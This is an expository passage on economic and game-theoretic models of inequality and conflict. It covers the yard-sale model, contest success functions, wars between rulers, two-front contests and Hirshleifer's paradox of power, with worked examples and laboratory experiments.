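In the urn model, resources come from outside and nobody loses any. Physicists who study inequality have a similar model, called the yard-sale model, in which the winner takes from the loser. Two agents meet at random and bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin. Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, interpret the transfer as resulting from a mistake in trade, such as paying too much or too little for something.

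Even though the coin is fair, the poorer agent tends to get poorer. Suppose each stake is 20% of the poorer agent's wealth. A win multiplies that wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each, in either order, leaves the agent with 96% of what it had. After 50 wins and 50 losses, it has 13% of its original wealth if it has been the poorer agent throughout. The Kelly fraction for a fair even-money bet is zero, so any regular stake is too large for steady growth. The richer agent stakes the same amount, but is harmed less because the stake is a smaller part of its wealth.

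Börgers and Greengard prove that one agent's share tends to 100% with probability one, however many agents there are. Their proof uses the sum of the squared shares, which is larger when wealth is more concentrated. If two agents hold half each and bet a tenth of the total, the sum rises from 0.50 to 0.52, whoever wins. In general, a bet of size w raises the sum's expected value by 2w². Since the sum cannot exceed 1, the stakes must shrink towards zero. Each stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, so eventually only one agent can have substantial wealth.

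Each agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share of the wealth, as in the gambler's ruin with even odds. An agent that starts with 25% has a 25% chance. Each agent's expected wealth stays constant, but the typical agent loses nearly all it has. The proof that wealth concentrates also holds if the coin favours the richer agent, a form of cumulative advantage. A wealth tax, however low, prevents complete concentration if the proceeds are split equally, because each agent always has at least its share of the proceeds.

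### How large a bias towards the poorer agent prevents concentration

A coin that favours the poorer agent can also prevent concentration, but a slight bias isn't enough. Let f be the fraction staked and π the poorer agent's chance of winning. As in the Kelly calculation, its typical wealth grows only if the average logarithm of the multiplier is positive:

π ln(1 + f) + (1 - π) ln(1 - f) > 0

Solving for π gives the threshold that Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel (2012), in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks*, report:

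π* = ln(1 - f) / (ln(1 - f) - ln(1 + f))

The threshold π* is 52.5% for a stake of 10%, 55% for a stake of 20%, and 63% for a stake of 50%. If the poorer agent's chance of winning is between 50% and π*, it gains wealth on average but typically gets poorer. With a 20% stake and a 52% chance of winning, its expected wealth rises by 0.8% per bet, but its typical wealth falls by 1.2%. A poor agent can therefore end up with almost nothing even when it is the stronger side.

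The same threshold held in Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel's simulations when agents could trade only with their neighbours in a network. Below the threshold, wealth collected with several locally rich agents instead of one, and their neighbours had almost nothing left to bet.

In *Does a rising tide lift all boats?* (2026), the poorer agent's chance of winning is one half plus a protection factor times the wealth gap between the two agents, measured as a fraction of their combined wealth. Two equally rich agents therefore have equal chances, and the poorer agent gets almost the full protection when it has almost nothing. By the formula for π*, with a stake of 20%, a protection factor slightly above 0.05 should be enough to stop wealth from concentrating completely.

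### When the richer side has more to lose

The yard-sale rule limits what a poorer agent can win, because the stake is a fraction of that agent's own wealth. If the stake is a fraction of the loser's wealth instead, the poorer agent gains much more from an upset. Suppose the richer agent has 80 units, the poorer has 20, and the loser gives up 20% of its holdings. The poorer agent then gains 16 units if it wins and loses 4 if it loses, so it breaks even on average with a 20% chance of winning.

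With a fair coin, this rule leads to a stable distribution of wealth (*Wealth Distributions in Asset Exchange Models*, 2010). But the richer agent loses on average, which is why researchers call these "theft and fraud" models (*Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, 2023). *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) objects that no agent interested in profit would agree to trade with a poorer one on these terms. That is a good objection for trade, which people can refuse, but a weaker one for fights.

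Hickey and Davidsen (2017), in *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, use this rule to model fights among animals. The loser of each fight gives the winner a fixed fraction of its own status, and the chance of winning follows the ratio form with λ = 1 and status in place of effort. Hickey and Davidsen chose the rule because, among primates, a few defeats by the same lower-ranking opponent can reverse two animals' ranks.

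When γ = 0, status has no effect on who wins, and the distribution of status is stable. For every positive γ that Hickey and Davidsen simulated, the distribution moved towards a state in which one individual has virtually all the status. This happens quickly when γ is large, but can take so long when γ is small that the hierarchy looks stable.

This is surprising when γ is below 1, because the lower-status animal then gains status on average from each fight. Suppose γ = 0.5, the loser gives up 20% of its status, and one animal has 10,000 times the status of the other. The lower-status animal wins only 1% of the time, but a win adds 2,000 times its current status. Its expected gain is very large, yet its typical status falls by about 14% per fight. As in the 30-to-1 game, most of the expected gain comes from upsets that may not happen in time. Here each defeat also makes the next upset less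 likely, so a losing run can go on forever.

Hickey and Davidsen compared the model with records of fights among 26 female mountain goats over four summers. The higher-ranking goat nearly always won, and the ranking changed little from year to year. Simulations with γ = 0.99 and a loss of 1% of status per fight produced similar results. In these simulations, one individual gained nearly all the status over a timescale of about 59 years. Mountain goats live for 12 to 15 years, so births and deaths would interrupt the process long before it finished.

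The match is weak evidence that winning makes goats stronger. A goat's rank depends heavily on age, and older goats almost always beat younger ones, so the ranking might look much the same even if past fights had no effect.

Lower-ranking individuals may also avoid fights they expect to lose. *A Model of Wealth Accumulation* (Gibaud and Weibull, 2018) simulates a population whose members meet in pairs and either seek a compromise or fight over new resources. When wealth makes an individual more likely to win, unequal opponents can fight less often. This may raise total wealth, since fights are costly, but inequality can persist.

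### An experiment with elections

It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether winning itself helps people win again, because talented people win both early and late. In *Ruling the Roost*, Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024) tested this in a laboratory game with 456 students in Singapore. The students played in groups of six for 30 rounds. In nearly every round, an election decided who got a new "chicken", which stood for a position of power. Each chicken lived for five rounds and laid two eggs per round, which the players exchanged for money at the end.

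Players chose whether to run or to vote, and one randomly selected voter's choice decided the election. In 55 of the groups, candidates could promise that voter some of the eggs their chickens had just laid, which the paper calls patronage. In the other 21 groups, candidates could promise nothing, so they couldn't use their chickens to buy votes.

With patronage, the most successful player in each group won 49.5% of the chickens on average and the least successful won 2.1%. Without it, the figures were 20.2% and 12.8%. An equal division would have given each player 16.7%.

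To separate luck from talent, Akerlof and colleagues looked at tied elections, where chance decided the winner. With patronage, the lucky winners won later elections 12.8 percentage points more often than the candidates they had tied with. Without patronage, they won 6.9 points less often, apparently because voters preferred candidates who had fewer chickens. The first election, when nobody had a record or any chickens, gave a similar result. With patronage, its winner later won 15.8 points more often than the losers.

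Small differences in how people played also grew. Women and men won at similar rates in the early rounds with patronage, but the ratio of women's to men's win rates fell by 1.3% per round, or 37.7% over the game. The players didn't know each other's gender, so discrimination can't explain this. As in the urn model, a slight initial difference can become large when each win makes the next more likely.

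The concentration was still much less extreme than in theory. If all players care only about their own eggs and there are enough of them, the first winner should win every later election, face no opponents and give nothing away. In this study, a lord is a player who owns at least four of the five living chickens. From round six on, there was a lord in 40% of rounds, while the theory predicts one in every round. Lords lasted 10.1 rounds on average instead of the predicted 25, faced opponents in 87.7% of the elections they entered, and pledged 35% of their eggs.

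Generosity doesn't seem to be the main reason. Only 15.7% of lords' tenures ended because the lord chose not to run. In 69.9% of cases, the lord promised more than anyone else but still lost. When Akerlof and colleagues took the size of the promises into account, voters were less likely to choose a candidate with more chickens. The theory may have failed to predict this partly because it assumes a large group, in which each voter has little reason to give up eggs to weaken the leader. Voters have more reason to do so in a group of six.

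This suggests that a weaker side can limit cumulative advantage if others will pay to help it, which can't happen in a two-sided contest. But the help often went to one player. In 52.1% of the groups that had a lord, the first lord lost power and another took over.

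## Who gains from fighting when each side stakes all it has?

In the yard-sale model, the richer agent never risks more than its poorer opponent owns. But a ruler who goes to war may stake a whole kingdom, and two firms may fight until one takes over the other. Suppose each side stakes everything it has on a single encounter and the winner takes all. If the two are equally skilled, the richer side is stronger, but whether it gains on average depends on decisiveness (γ).

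Suppose the richer side holds x and the poorer side holds y. The poorer side gains x if it wins and loses y if it loses, so it breaks even on average when the odds against it are x to y. Under the ratio form with equal skill, the odds against it are x^γ to y^γ, so it breaks even on average when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the odds against it are shorter than x to y, so fighting raises its expected holdings. When γ is above 1, the odds are longer, and fighting raises the richer side's expected holdings instead.

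*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017), a theoretical study of how empires form, calls a contest rich-rewarding if the richer side gains on average and poor-rewarding if the poorer side does. The table shows the poorer side's expected outcome when it starts with one unit.

| Decisiveness (γ) | Chance of winning against 2 units | Expected holdings | Chance of winning against 19 units | Expected holdings |
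|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.24 | 19% | 3.73 |
| 1 | 33% | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.3% | 0.06 |

A side can gain on average from fighting and still be likely to lose everything. At γ = 0.5, a side that starts with one unit against 19 ends with nearly four units on average, but it loses everything 81% of the time. When both sides are equally skilled, the poorer side is more likely to be ruined than to win, however low γ is.

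A difference in skill moves the threshold. At γ = 1, the more skilled side gains on average, however much each side holds. At γ = 2, if one side has one unit and the other has two, the side with one unit gains on average only if it is skilled enough to win more than two thirds of encounters between equal holdings.

The threshold stays at γ = 1 if each side stakes only a fixed fraction of its holdings, because the possible gain and loss shrink in the same proportion. The loser then survives, but it can still go on to lose nearly everything even when γ is below 1, as in the model of fights among mountain goats.

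In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) also let players stake a fraction of their resources. They simulated a grid of 10,000 players who could cooperate, exploit cooperators or fight. Fights only moved resources between players, and everyone lost 10% of their resources each round. Without cooperators to produce more, all holdings shrink towards zero, so even a player whose share of the total grows can end up with almost nothing.

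### When there is a third side

A side that expects to lose from fighting may still do better to attack than to wait. Suppose three rulers hold 3, 2 and 1 units, and γ = 2. If the poorest attacks the ruler with 2 units and then the one with 3, it wins both wars 10% of the time. If it waits until the other two have fought, it faces the winner, who now has 5 units, and wins only 4% of the time. But at γ = 0.5, waiting is better, with a 31% chance of final victory compared to 21% for the best order of attack.

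Dziubiński and colleagues prove that in a rich-rewarding contest with three or more rulers, every ruler, even the poorest, attacks a neighbour at the first opportunity. The wars continue until one ruler has everything. They assume that every ruler can reach every other, if necessary by conquering the kingdoms in between.

A poorer side can also become the richer one by beating a side that is poorer still. Suppose γ = 8 and three neighbouring rulers hold 10, 6 and 5 units. The ruler with 6 units would have less than a 2% chance against the richest. If it gets to move first, it can attack the ruler with 5 units and, if it wins, face the richest with 11 units against 10. Its chance of winning both wars is 55%.

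Earlier work found similar thresholds. According to Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), rivals can coexist without a common ruler only if decisiveness is low enough and each has more income than it needs to survive. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) considers states that bargain over territory that will strengthen them later. In Dziubiński and colleagues' summary of his result, one state ends up with all the territory in the rich-rewarding case, and the two states end up with equal amounts in the poor-rewarding case.

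### Fighting on two fronts

A conflict can be rich-rewarding on one front and poor-rewarding on another. In *Contests in two fronts*, De Miguel-Arribas, Morón-Vidal and colleagues (2024) model a war with a conventional front, where γ is above 1, and a guerrilla front, where γ is below 1. They suggest the model could also describe two firms competing through both expensive and cheap marketing.

Each side divides everything it has between the two fronts, and the battles take place at the same time. A side that wins both takes all the resources. If each side wins one, then under one rule both sides get back what they had and fight again, and under the other the winner of each front takes everything both sides put there. The numbers below use the paper's main example, with γ = 5 on the conventional front and γ = 0.5 on the guerrilla front. The richer side starts with one unit and the poorer side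 with r units, where r is the resource ratio.

### If a split restores both sides' holdings

Under this rule, both sides put the same fraction of their resources into the conventional front in any Nash equilibrium, because they face the same trade-off between the fronts. The trade-off is the same because the odds on each front depend only on the ratio of the two efforts, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The ratio of efforts is therefore r on both fronts, so the odds in favour of the richer side are 1/r^5 on the conventional front and 1/r^0.5 on the guerrilla front.

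Let P and Q be the richer side's chances of winning these two battles. It wins the war in a given round with probability PQ, and the poorer side does so with probability (1 - P)(1 - Q). After a split they start again from the same position, so splits delay the end but don't change the odds of final victory, which are

PQ / ((1 - P)(1 - Q)) = (1/r^5) × (1/r^0.5) = 1/r^5.5

A single contest with γ = 5.5 would give the same odds. In general, repeated fighting on two fronts gives the same odds as one contest whose decisiveness is the sum of the two fronts' values.

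Another way to get this result is to add up the richer side's chances of winning after no splits, one split, two splits and so on. If S is the probability of a split, the sum is

PQ × (1 + S + S² + ...) = PQ / (1 - S)

(The paper's printed sum starts at k = 1, which leaves out a victory in the first round. Its final result is correct, but requires the sum to start at k = 0.)

Suppose r is 0.8. In equilibrium, each side puts about 89% of its resources into the conventional front. The poorer side has a 25% chance of winning there and a 47% chance on the guerrilla front. It wins both battles 12% of the time and loses both 40% of the time, so if the sides fight until one wins both, its chance of final victory is 23%. One round reduces its expected holdings from 0.8 to 0.60 units. Fighting to the end reduces them to 0.41, because each split leads to another round that favours the richer side.

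The guerrilla front hurts the poorer side here, lowering its chance of taking everything from 24.7% in a single conventional battle to 22.7% with both fronts. To take everything, the poorer side must win on both fronts at once, and it is less likely than its opponent to win on either.

### If the winner of each front takes what is there

When a split no longer restores holdings, the poorer side does best by putting everything into the guerrilla front, provided r is below about 0.79. The richer side then wins the conventional front unopposed and gets back whatever it put there, so it can't be ruined. It only has to decide how much to risk on the guerrilla front.

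Let z be the poorer side's effort on the guerrilla front divided by the richer side's. The richer side should add effort until another unit raises its expected holdings on that front by exactly one unit. For γ = 0.5, this condition simplifies to

½(1 + z) = 1 + √z

The solution is z = (1 + √2)², or about 5.83. The poorer side therefore has 5.83 times as much on the guerrilla front as its opponent, and wins there with probability √z/(1 + √z), or 71%. This probability doesn't depend on r.

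Suppose the poorer side starts with 0.5 units and the richer side with one. The richer side puts 0.086 units into the guerrilla front and the remaining 0.914 into the conventional front. If the poorer side wins on the guerrilla front, it has 0.586 units against 0.914, and the resource ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.64. After a second win it has 0.686 units against 0.814, a ratio of 0.84. There is no equilibrium at that ratio, and de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues assume that the fighting stops.

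The poorer side wins twice in a row with probability 0.71², or about half. When it does, it ends nearly equal to its opponent; otherwise it is ruined. Its expected holdings fall from 0.5 to about 0.34 units.

The poorer side loses resources on average on the guerrilla front, despite having a 71% chance of winning each battle there. This is because a poor-rewarding front favours whichever side has less at stake there, and on the guerrilla front that is the richer side. In the first round, the richer side risks 0.086 units for a 29% chance of taking the poorer side's 0.5, so its expected holdings on that front are 0.17 units, twice what it put in. The poorer side has no better option, because moving resources to the conventional front would lower its expected holdings further.

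### Does a missing equilibrium mean peace?

De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues treat the absence of a Nash equilibrium as peace. They predict peace when r is below about 0.78 if a split outcome restores each side's holdings, and when r is above about 0.79 if the winner of each front takes the resources there.

However, a missing equilibrium means only that, for any pair of definite plans, at least one side would want to change its own. This can easily happen when decisiveness is high. At γ = 5, a small effort against a large one achieves almost nothing, but the chance of winning rises steeply as the efforts become similar. A small change in one side's plan can therefore lead the other to move nearly all its resources to a different front. *Interconnected Contests* (2025) proves that its own model always has an equilibrium in definite efforts when γ is at most 1, because each additional unit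 of effort then raises the chance of winning by less than the one before.

The two-front model also assumes that a side will fight if it expects to end up with more than it has. By that standard, the richer side should often fight even when there is no equilibrium. For example, if a split restores holdings and r is 0.5, there is no equilibrium because the poorer side would respond to the richer side's plan by abandoning the conventional front. But then the richer side cannot lose both battles, so it either takes everything or gets its resources back. If it puts 62% of its resources into the conventional front, it can expect at least 1.23 units after one round, whatever the poorer side does.

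The same problem arises at the ratio of 0.84, where the fighting supposedly stops under the other rule. If the richer side puts 95% of its resources into the conventional front, its expected holdings rise by at least 12%, again whatever the poorer side does. A third round would reduce the poorer side's expected holdings, averaged over the whole war, from 0.34 to at most 0.29 units. So the near-equal outcome depends on assuming that the richer side will stop when it could still gain by fighting.

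Peace might still follow from something outside the model, such as an agreement or the cost of war. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions of perfect rationality and perfect information may be too rigid for practical use.

### Risk aversion and destruction

The threshold at γ = 1 applies to sides that care only about expected holdings. A side that fears ruin may refuse a fight that would make it richer on average. Dziubiński and colleagues show that risk aversion works like a cost of conflict, because a risk-averse side values the combined resources at less than the sum of its values for the two separate holdings.

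For example, suppose each side values its holdings at their square root. At γ = 0.5, the poorer side wins with probability √y/(√x + √y), and victory is worth √(x + y). It would fight only if

√(x + y) × √y / (√x + √y) > √y

This requires √(x + y) to be greater than √x + √y, which is impossible when x and y are both positive. So at γ = 0.5 the poorer side never wants to fight, however rich its opponent is. At γ = 2, a side with two units against one would also refuse. It has an 80% chance of winning all three units, which it values at 0.8 × √3 = 1.39, but keeping its two units is worth √2 = 1.41.

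Destruction also makes fighting less attractive. Dziubiński and colleagues consider wars that destroy a fixed fraction of the two sides' combined resources. They find that in a rich-rewarding contest, the richer side then gains only if its opponent is neither too poor nor too close to it in resources. A very poor opponent has too little to make up for the damage, and one that is nearly as rich is too likely to win.

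Suppose γ = 2 and war destroys 10% of both sides' resources. A side with 100 units gains on average only by attacking an opponent with between 13 and 77 units. Without destruction, it would gain on average from attacking any poorer opponent. If γ is 0.5 and war still destroys 10%, the poorer side gains on average only if its opponent has at least 1.45 times its resources.

### Which side of the threshold are real contests on?

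Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear empirical evidence on the form of contest success functions in war. They cite the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who argued from the Napoleonic Wars that an army twice as large as its opponent almost never lost. In the ratio form with equal skill, an army with that advantage wins 80% of the time at γ = 2 and 94% at γ = 4. If Clausewitz was right, battles between armies were strongly rich-rewarding. But γ may differ between battles and wars, because the result of a battle depends on the troops present, while a war can depend on everything a country is able and willing to commit.

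Under the difference form, the richer side's advantage depends on the scale of the contest, so a fight that favours the poorer side can come to favour the richer one if both sides grow in the same proportion. With γ = 0.04, a side that stakes one unit against two can expect 1.47 units, so it gains from fighting, but a side that stakes 100 units against 200 can expect only 5.4. At this value of γ, the contest is poor-rewarding when both sides have less than 25 units and rich-rewarding when both have more.

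## Why might the poorer side fight harder, and does that close the gap?

A country needs both farms and soldiers, and what it spends on one it can't spend on the other. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, studied how two sides make this choice when one has more resources than the other. He argued that poorer sides often improve their position relative to richer ones, which is a paradox because one might expect the strong to grow ever stronger. His explanation is that a poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

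### Producing or fighting

In Hirshleifer's model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts determine how much of it each gets, according to the ratio form.

Suppose the richer side has 200 units of resources and the poorer side has 100. The two sides are equally skilled, γ = 1, and each unit put into production adds one unit to the pool. If both put half their resources into fighting, their efforts are 100 and 50, and the pool holds 150 units. The richer side gets 100 of them and the poorer side gets 50, so the ratio between them stays at 2 to 1.

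Both sides would want to change this allocation. If the poorer side moves one more unit from production to fighting, its larger share of the pool is worth about 0.67 units. The pool shrinks by one unit, but the poorer side would have received only a third of that, so its net gain is about 0.33 units. With the same move, the richer side would gain 0.33 units and lose 0.67, so it does better to move resources from fighting to production.

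To find where this ends, let x and y be the fighting efforts of the richer and poorer sides, R their total resources, and p the richer side's share of the pool. The pool then holds R - x - y. One more unit of fighting raises the richer side's share by γp(1 - p)/x and costs it p units of output. At its best effort the gain equals the cost:

γp(1 - p)(R - x - y) / x = p

Solving this for x, and doing the same for the poorer side, gives

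x = γ(1 - p)(R - x - y) and y = γp(R - x - y)

Dividing the first by the second gives x/y = (1 - p)/p. Under the ratio form (1 - p)/p is also (y/x)^γ, and the two can be equal only if x = y. Each side therefore gets half the pool, and substituting p = ½ back in gives

x = y = γR / (2(1 + γ))

If the richer side has 200 units, the poorer side has 100, and γ = 1, each side spends 75 on fighting. That is 37.5% of the richer side's resources and 75% of the poorer side's. The richer side produces 125 units with what remains, and the poorer side produces 25. Each side receives half of the combined 150, so their incomes are equal even though one started with twice the resources of the other.

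### When the poorer side runs out

The poorer side doesn't always have enough resources to match its opponent. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, it does only if r, the ratio of its resources to the richer side's, is greater than γ/(2 + γ). At γ = 1, the poorer side needs more than a third of what the richer side has.

Suppose the richer side has 400 units and the poorer side still has 100. Both would like to spend 125 on fighting. The poorer side spends all 100 and produces nothing. The richer side's best effort then satisfies

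x = 100(400 - x) / (x + 100)

which simplifies to x² + 200x = 40,000, so x is about 124. The pool holds 276 units, of which the richer side gets 153 and the poorer side 124. Incomes are no longer equal, but a 4 to 1 gap has shrunk to about 1.24 to 1.

According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, Hirshleifer distinguished two forms of the paradox. In the strong form, the two sides end up with equal incomes despite unequal resources, for example when one has 200 units and the other has 100. In the weak form, their incomes differ by less than their resources do, for example when one has 400 units and the other has 100.

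A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make the poorer side better off. If neither side could take the other's output, a poorer side with 100 units of resources would have an income of 100. Against an opponent with 200 units, it receives 75. Both sides lose from the conflict, but the richer side loses more. Against an opponent with 400 units, the poorer side receives 124, so it gains from the conflict.

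At γ = 1, the poorer side ends up with more than it could have produced alone only if its opponent has more than three times its resources. At γ = 2, the opponent must have more than seven times as much, and at γ = 3, more than 31 times. So the sides with the most to gain from fighting over a common pool are those much poorer than their opponents.

If the winner takes the whole pool, these incomes are also only averages. With 200 units against 100, each side would have an even chance of receiving 150 or nothing. The poorer side's odds are much better than if both had staked everything, but it would still end up with nothing half the time.

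### Why high decisiveness favours the richer side

Hirshleifer found that the richer side increases its relative advantage only when decisiveness is high enough. The table shows what happens in the additive model when the richer side has 400 units and the poorer side has 100.

| Decisiveness (γ) | Fighting effort, richer : poorer | Income, richer : poorer | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 : 83 | 167 : 167 | 1 |
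| 1 | 124 : 100 | 153 : 124 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 151 : 100 | 173 : 76 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 153 : 100 | 209 : 38 | 5.5 |

Higher decisiveness (γ) raises the return to fighting, so both sides want to fight more, and the poorer side reaches the limit of its resources at a smaller resource gap. At γ = 1 it can match the effort of an opponent with up to three times its resources, but at γ = 4 only one with up to 1.5 times. Beyond those ratios, the richer side puts in more effort than the poorer side can, and a higher γ increases the advantage this gives. In the table, the richer side's effort hardly changes between γ = 2 and γ = 4, but the poorer side's income falls by half.

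How high must γ be before the gap widens? Measure everything in units of the poorer side's resources, so that it puts in 1 and the richer side puts in x out of 1/r. Incomes then stand in the ratio x^γ to 1, and the richer side's best effort satisfies

x^(γ + 1) + (1 + γ)x = γ/r

The gap in income equals the gap in resources if x^γ = 1/r. Substituting this and dividing by x gives

x^γ - γx^(γ - 1) + γ + 1 = 0

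When γ is above 1, the left side is smallest at x = γ - 1, where it equals γ + 1 - (γ - 1)^(γ - 1). This is positive for γ below 3 and zero at γ = 3. So if γ is below 3, fighting narrows the gap however unequal the two sides are. At γ = 3, it leaves a gap of 8 to 1 unchanged and narrows every other gap. A gap of 4 to 1 starts to widen when γ passes about 3.2, and a gap of 2 to 1 when γ passes about 4.3.

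This threshold is much higher than the threshold of γ = 1 in all-or-nothing contests, where the poorer side cannot fight harder because both sides already commit everything.

In conflicts between groups, the paradox of power can hold or fail depending on how decisive the fights within each group are. But *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (2014) finds that one group goes extinct once fights between groups are decisive enough.

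### Where the wealth comes from

So far, the richer side has been richer because it has more resources. A side can also be richer because it uses the same resources more productively, and fighting can then leave it poorer than its rival. The more productive side gives up more output for every soldier it equips, so it has more reason to produce rather than arm.

Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, but one produces two units of output from each unit and the other produces one. With secure property, their incomes would be 200 and 100. When they fight over a common pool at γ = 1, the more productive side puts 44 units into fighting and the other puts in 62. Their remaining resources produce a pool of 150 units. The more productive side receives 62 of these and the less productive side 88, reversing the order of incomes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show more generally that a side's share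 can fall as its productivity rises.

The way the two sides' outputs combine matters too. Adding them up makes sense if both grow wheat, but perhaps one side mines ore and the other smelts it. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, restates Hirshleifer's general formula for the pool, which is

A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s

E₁ and E₂ are the resources that the richer and poorer sides put into production, A is overall productivity, and s measures how much the two sides' outputs complement each other. At s = 1, the outputs are added together. At higher values, each side's production is worth more when the other side produces a lot.

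Working out each side's best effort as before, as long as neither runs out, gives

(x/y)^(1 + γ) = (E₁/E₂)^((s - 1)/s)

(Heley's printed equations for the best efforts contain E₂^(1 - s) where they should have E₂^(1/s).) At s = 1 the right-hand side of the equation is 1, so both sides fight equally hard. When s is above 1, the side that produces more also fights more. The poorer side's output is scarcer and therefore more valuable to the pool, so the poorer side has a reason to produce more and fight less.

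If the richer side has 200 units and the poorer side has 100, with γ = 1 and s = 2, the richer side spends about 81 units on fighting and the poorer side about 61. The ratio of their incomes is then 1.32 to 1, so the gap narrows but does not close, and only the weak form of the paradox holds. Two trading partners that depend on each other should therefore remain somewhat more unequal than two rivals that produce the same thing.

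### If the prize comes from outside

In the first section's contest for an outside prize of 100 units, two equally skilled sides each spend 25 and net 25 on average, whatever their wealth. If they start with 200 and 100 units, they end with 225 and 125 on average. The ratio of their wealth falls from 2 to 1.8, but the richer side is still 100 units ahead. Fighting over a common pool equalises wealth much more because it puts the richer side's own output at stake.

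Budgets start to matter when the poorer side has less than 25 units, a quarter of the prize. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyzes this case. If the poorer side has only nine units, it spends them all, and the richer side's best response is to spend 21, slightly less than it would against an equal. The poorer side wins 30% of the time and nets 21 units on average, while the richer side nets 49.

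Even a very small budget can bring a good return. A side with a single unit wins 10% of the time against an opponent that spends nine, so it nets nine units on average. But it loses its only unit in the other 90% of cases.

If the prize is large compared to both sides' budgets, the paradox disappears. For example, if the prize is 100 units and the budgets are 20 and 10, each budget is less than a quarter of the prize, so both sides spend everything. They win with probabilities of two thirds and one third, and their average holdings after the contest are 67 and 33 units, still in a ratio of 2 to 1. The sides end up equal only if the poorer side has enough resources for all the fighting it wants to do, and it wants to do more when the prize is more valuable.

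### Experiments with production and fighting

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. In each pair, both subjects divided an endowment between an activity that increased the pair's total income and one that increased their own share of it. Some kept the same partner in every round, while others had a new one each round.

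Durham and colleagues found that the Nash equilibrium described behaviour far better than the main alternative, cooperation, in which both subjects fight less so that the pair earns more. Subjects still cooperated somewhat more than the equilibrium predicts, especially when they kept the same partner. Their choices in the sixteenth round were further from the equilibrium than their choices across all rounds. Partners also tended to depart from it in the same direction, which suggests that they learned to cooperate as they got to know each other.

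Duffy and Kim (2003) report in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* that under some of the rules for dividing income, the income gap became smaller than the endowment gap, which supports at least the weak form of the paradox. They also report that subjects produced less when the rules favoured appropriation more.

The paradox can survive some cooperation. If two sides with 200 and 100 units both cut their fighting effort from 75 units to 50, each receives 100 instead of 75, so their incomes remain equal. The poorer side loses its relative gain only if it cuts its effort by more than its opponent does.

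The experiments are good evidence that people respond to incentives roughly as Hirshleifer expected. They can't show how often real conflicts provide those incentives, because the experimenters imposed the common pool.

Later experiments cast some doubt on how accurately people choose their efforts. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017), subjects chose between production and protection before they bargained, and entered a winner-take-all contest if they disagreed. Endowments and the contest success function varied. Most subjects invested too much preparing for disagreement, yet many then compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. A poorer side that arms heavily may therefore get a settlement even when its opponent would have gained more by fighting.

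### Does more money mean more fighting?

Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, tested whether a larger budget makes a difference once a side can afford its preferred effort. Students in groups of three competed for 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. The equilibrium effort was 40 tokens, and each student had a budget of 90, 180 or 540 tokens per round, depending on the treatment.

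Average effort was 46 tokens with the small budget, 70 with the medium one and 46 with the large one. Effort rose from small to medium partly because the small budget limited spending. With the medium budget, 29% of individual efforts were above 90 tokens, more than subjects with the small budget could spend.

Baik and colleagues suspected that effort fell with the largest budget because richer subjects cared less about winning another 180 tokens. To check, they gave another set of subjects the medium budget and a fixed payment that they couldn't spend on the contest. These subjects put in less effort than those with the medium budget alone, and about as much as those with the large budget.

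This suggests another reason why a poorer side may fight harder, besides the choice between production and fighting. A prize that would transform a poor country's finances may make little difference to a rich one's. However, everyone in a group had the same budget, so Baik and colleagues didn't observe poor subjects competing against rich ones. Their results also suggest that a side can be too poor to fight hard, even when its budget exceeds the equilibrium effort.

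Miguel and colleagues found in 2004 that income losses from poor rainfall increased conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. People who have become poorer may value the spoils of fighting more. But drought also reduces what farmers can earn from production, which would increase fighting in Hirshleifer's model even if they valued the spoils no more than before.

### How much depends on the common pool

The strong form of the paradox holds only if all output can be captured. Suppose instead that each side is sure to keep half its output and only the other half goes into the pool. If the sides start with 200 and 100 units and γ = 1, each now spends 37.5 units on fighting, half as much as before. The richer side's income is 137.5 units and the poorer side's is 87.5.

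Both sides are better off than the 75 units each received when nothing was secure, but the richer side gains far more. Partial security therefore leaves only the weak form of the paradox. The poorer side might accept more inequality in exchange for safer property, since its own income rises.

Duffy and Kim studied how a group might obtain such security. In each round, ten subjects chose whether to be producers or predators, and producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. All had the same amount of time, so the experiment did not compare rich and poor. In the underlying theory, about 77% of people become predators, the remaining producers spend 77% of their time on defence, and everyone's income is about 5% of what a person could produce undisturbed. The subjects' behaviour was close to this prediction, although producers often defended themselves too little.

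In another treatment, an eleventh subject set the level of defence for all producers and earned the same as they did. In theory, this person will choose just enough defence to make predation unprofitable, so everyone will produce and income will rise to about 23% of the undisturbed level. Groups reached this outcome quickly. In a two-sided conflict, however, such a common authority would prevent the poorer side from capturing its opponent's output.

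Hirshleifer's model also leaves out destruction. If fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the pool, say 20%, neither side changes its effort, because what a side gains by fighting more and what it gives up both shrink by that fraction. With 200 units against 100 and γ = 1, each side receives 60 units instead of 75. The incomes are still equal, but the opponent must now be richer than before for the poorer side to end up with more than it started with.

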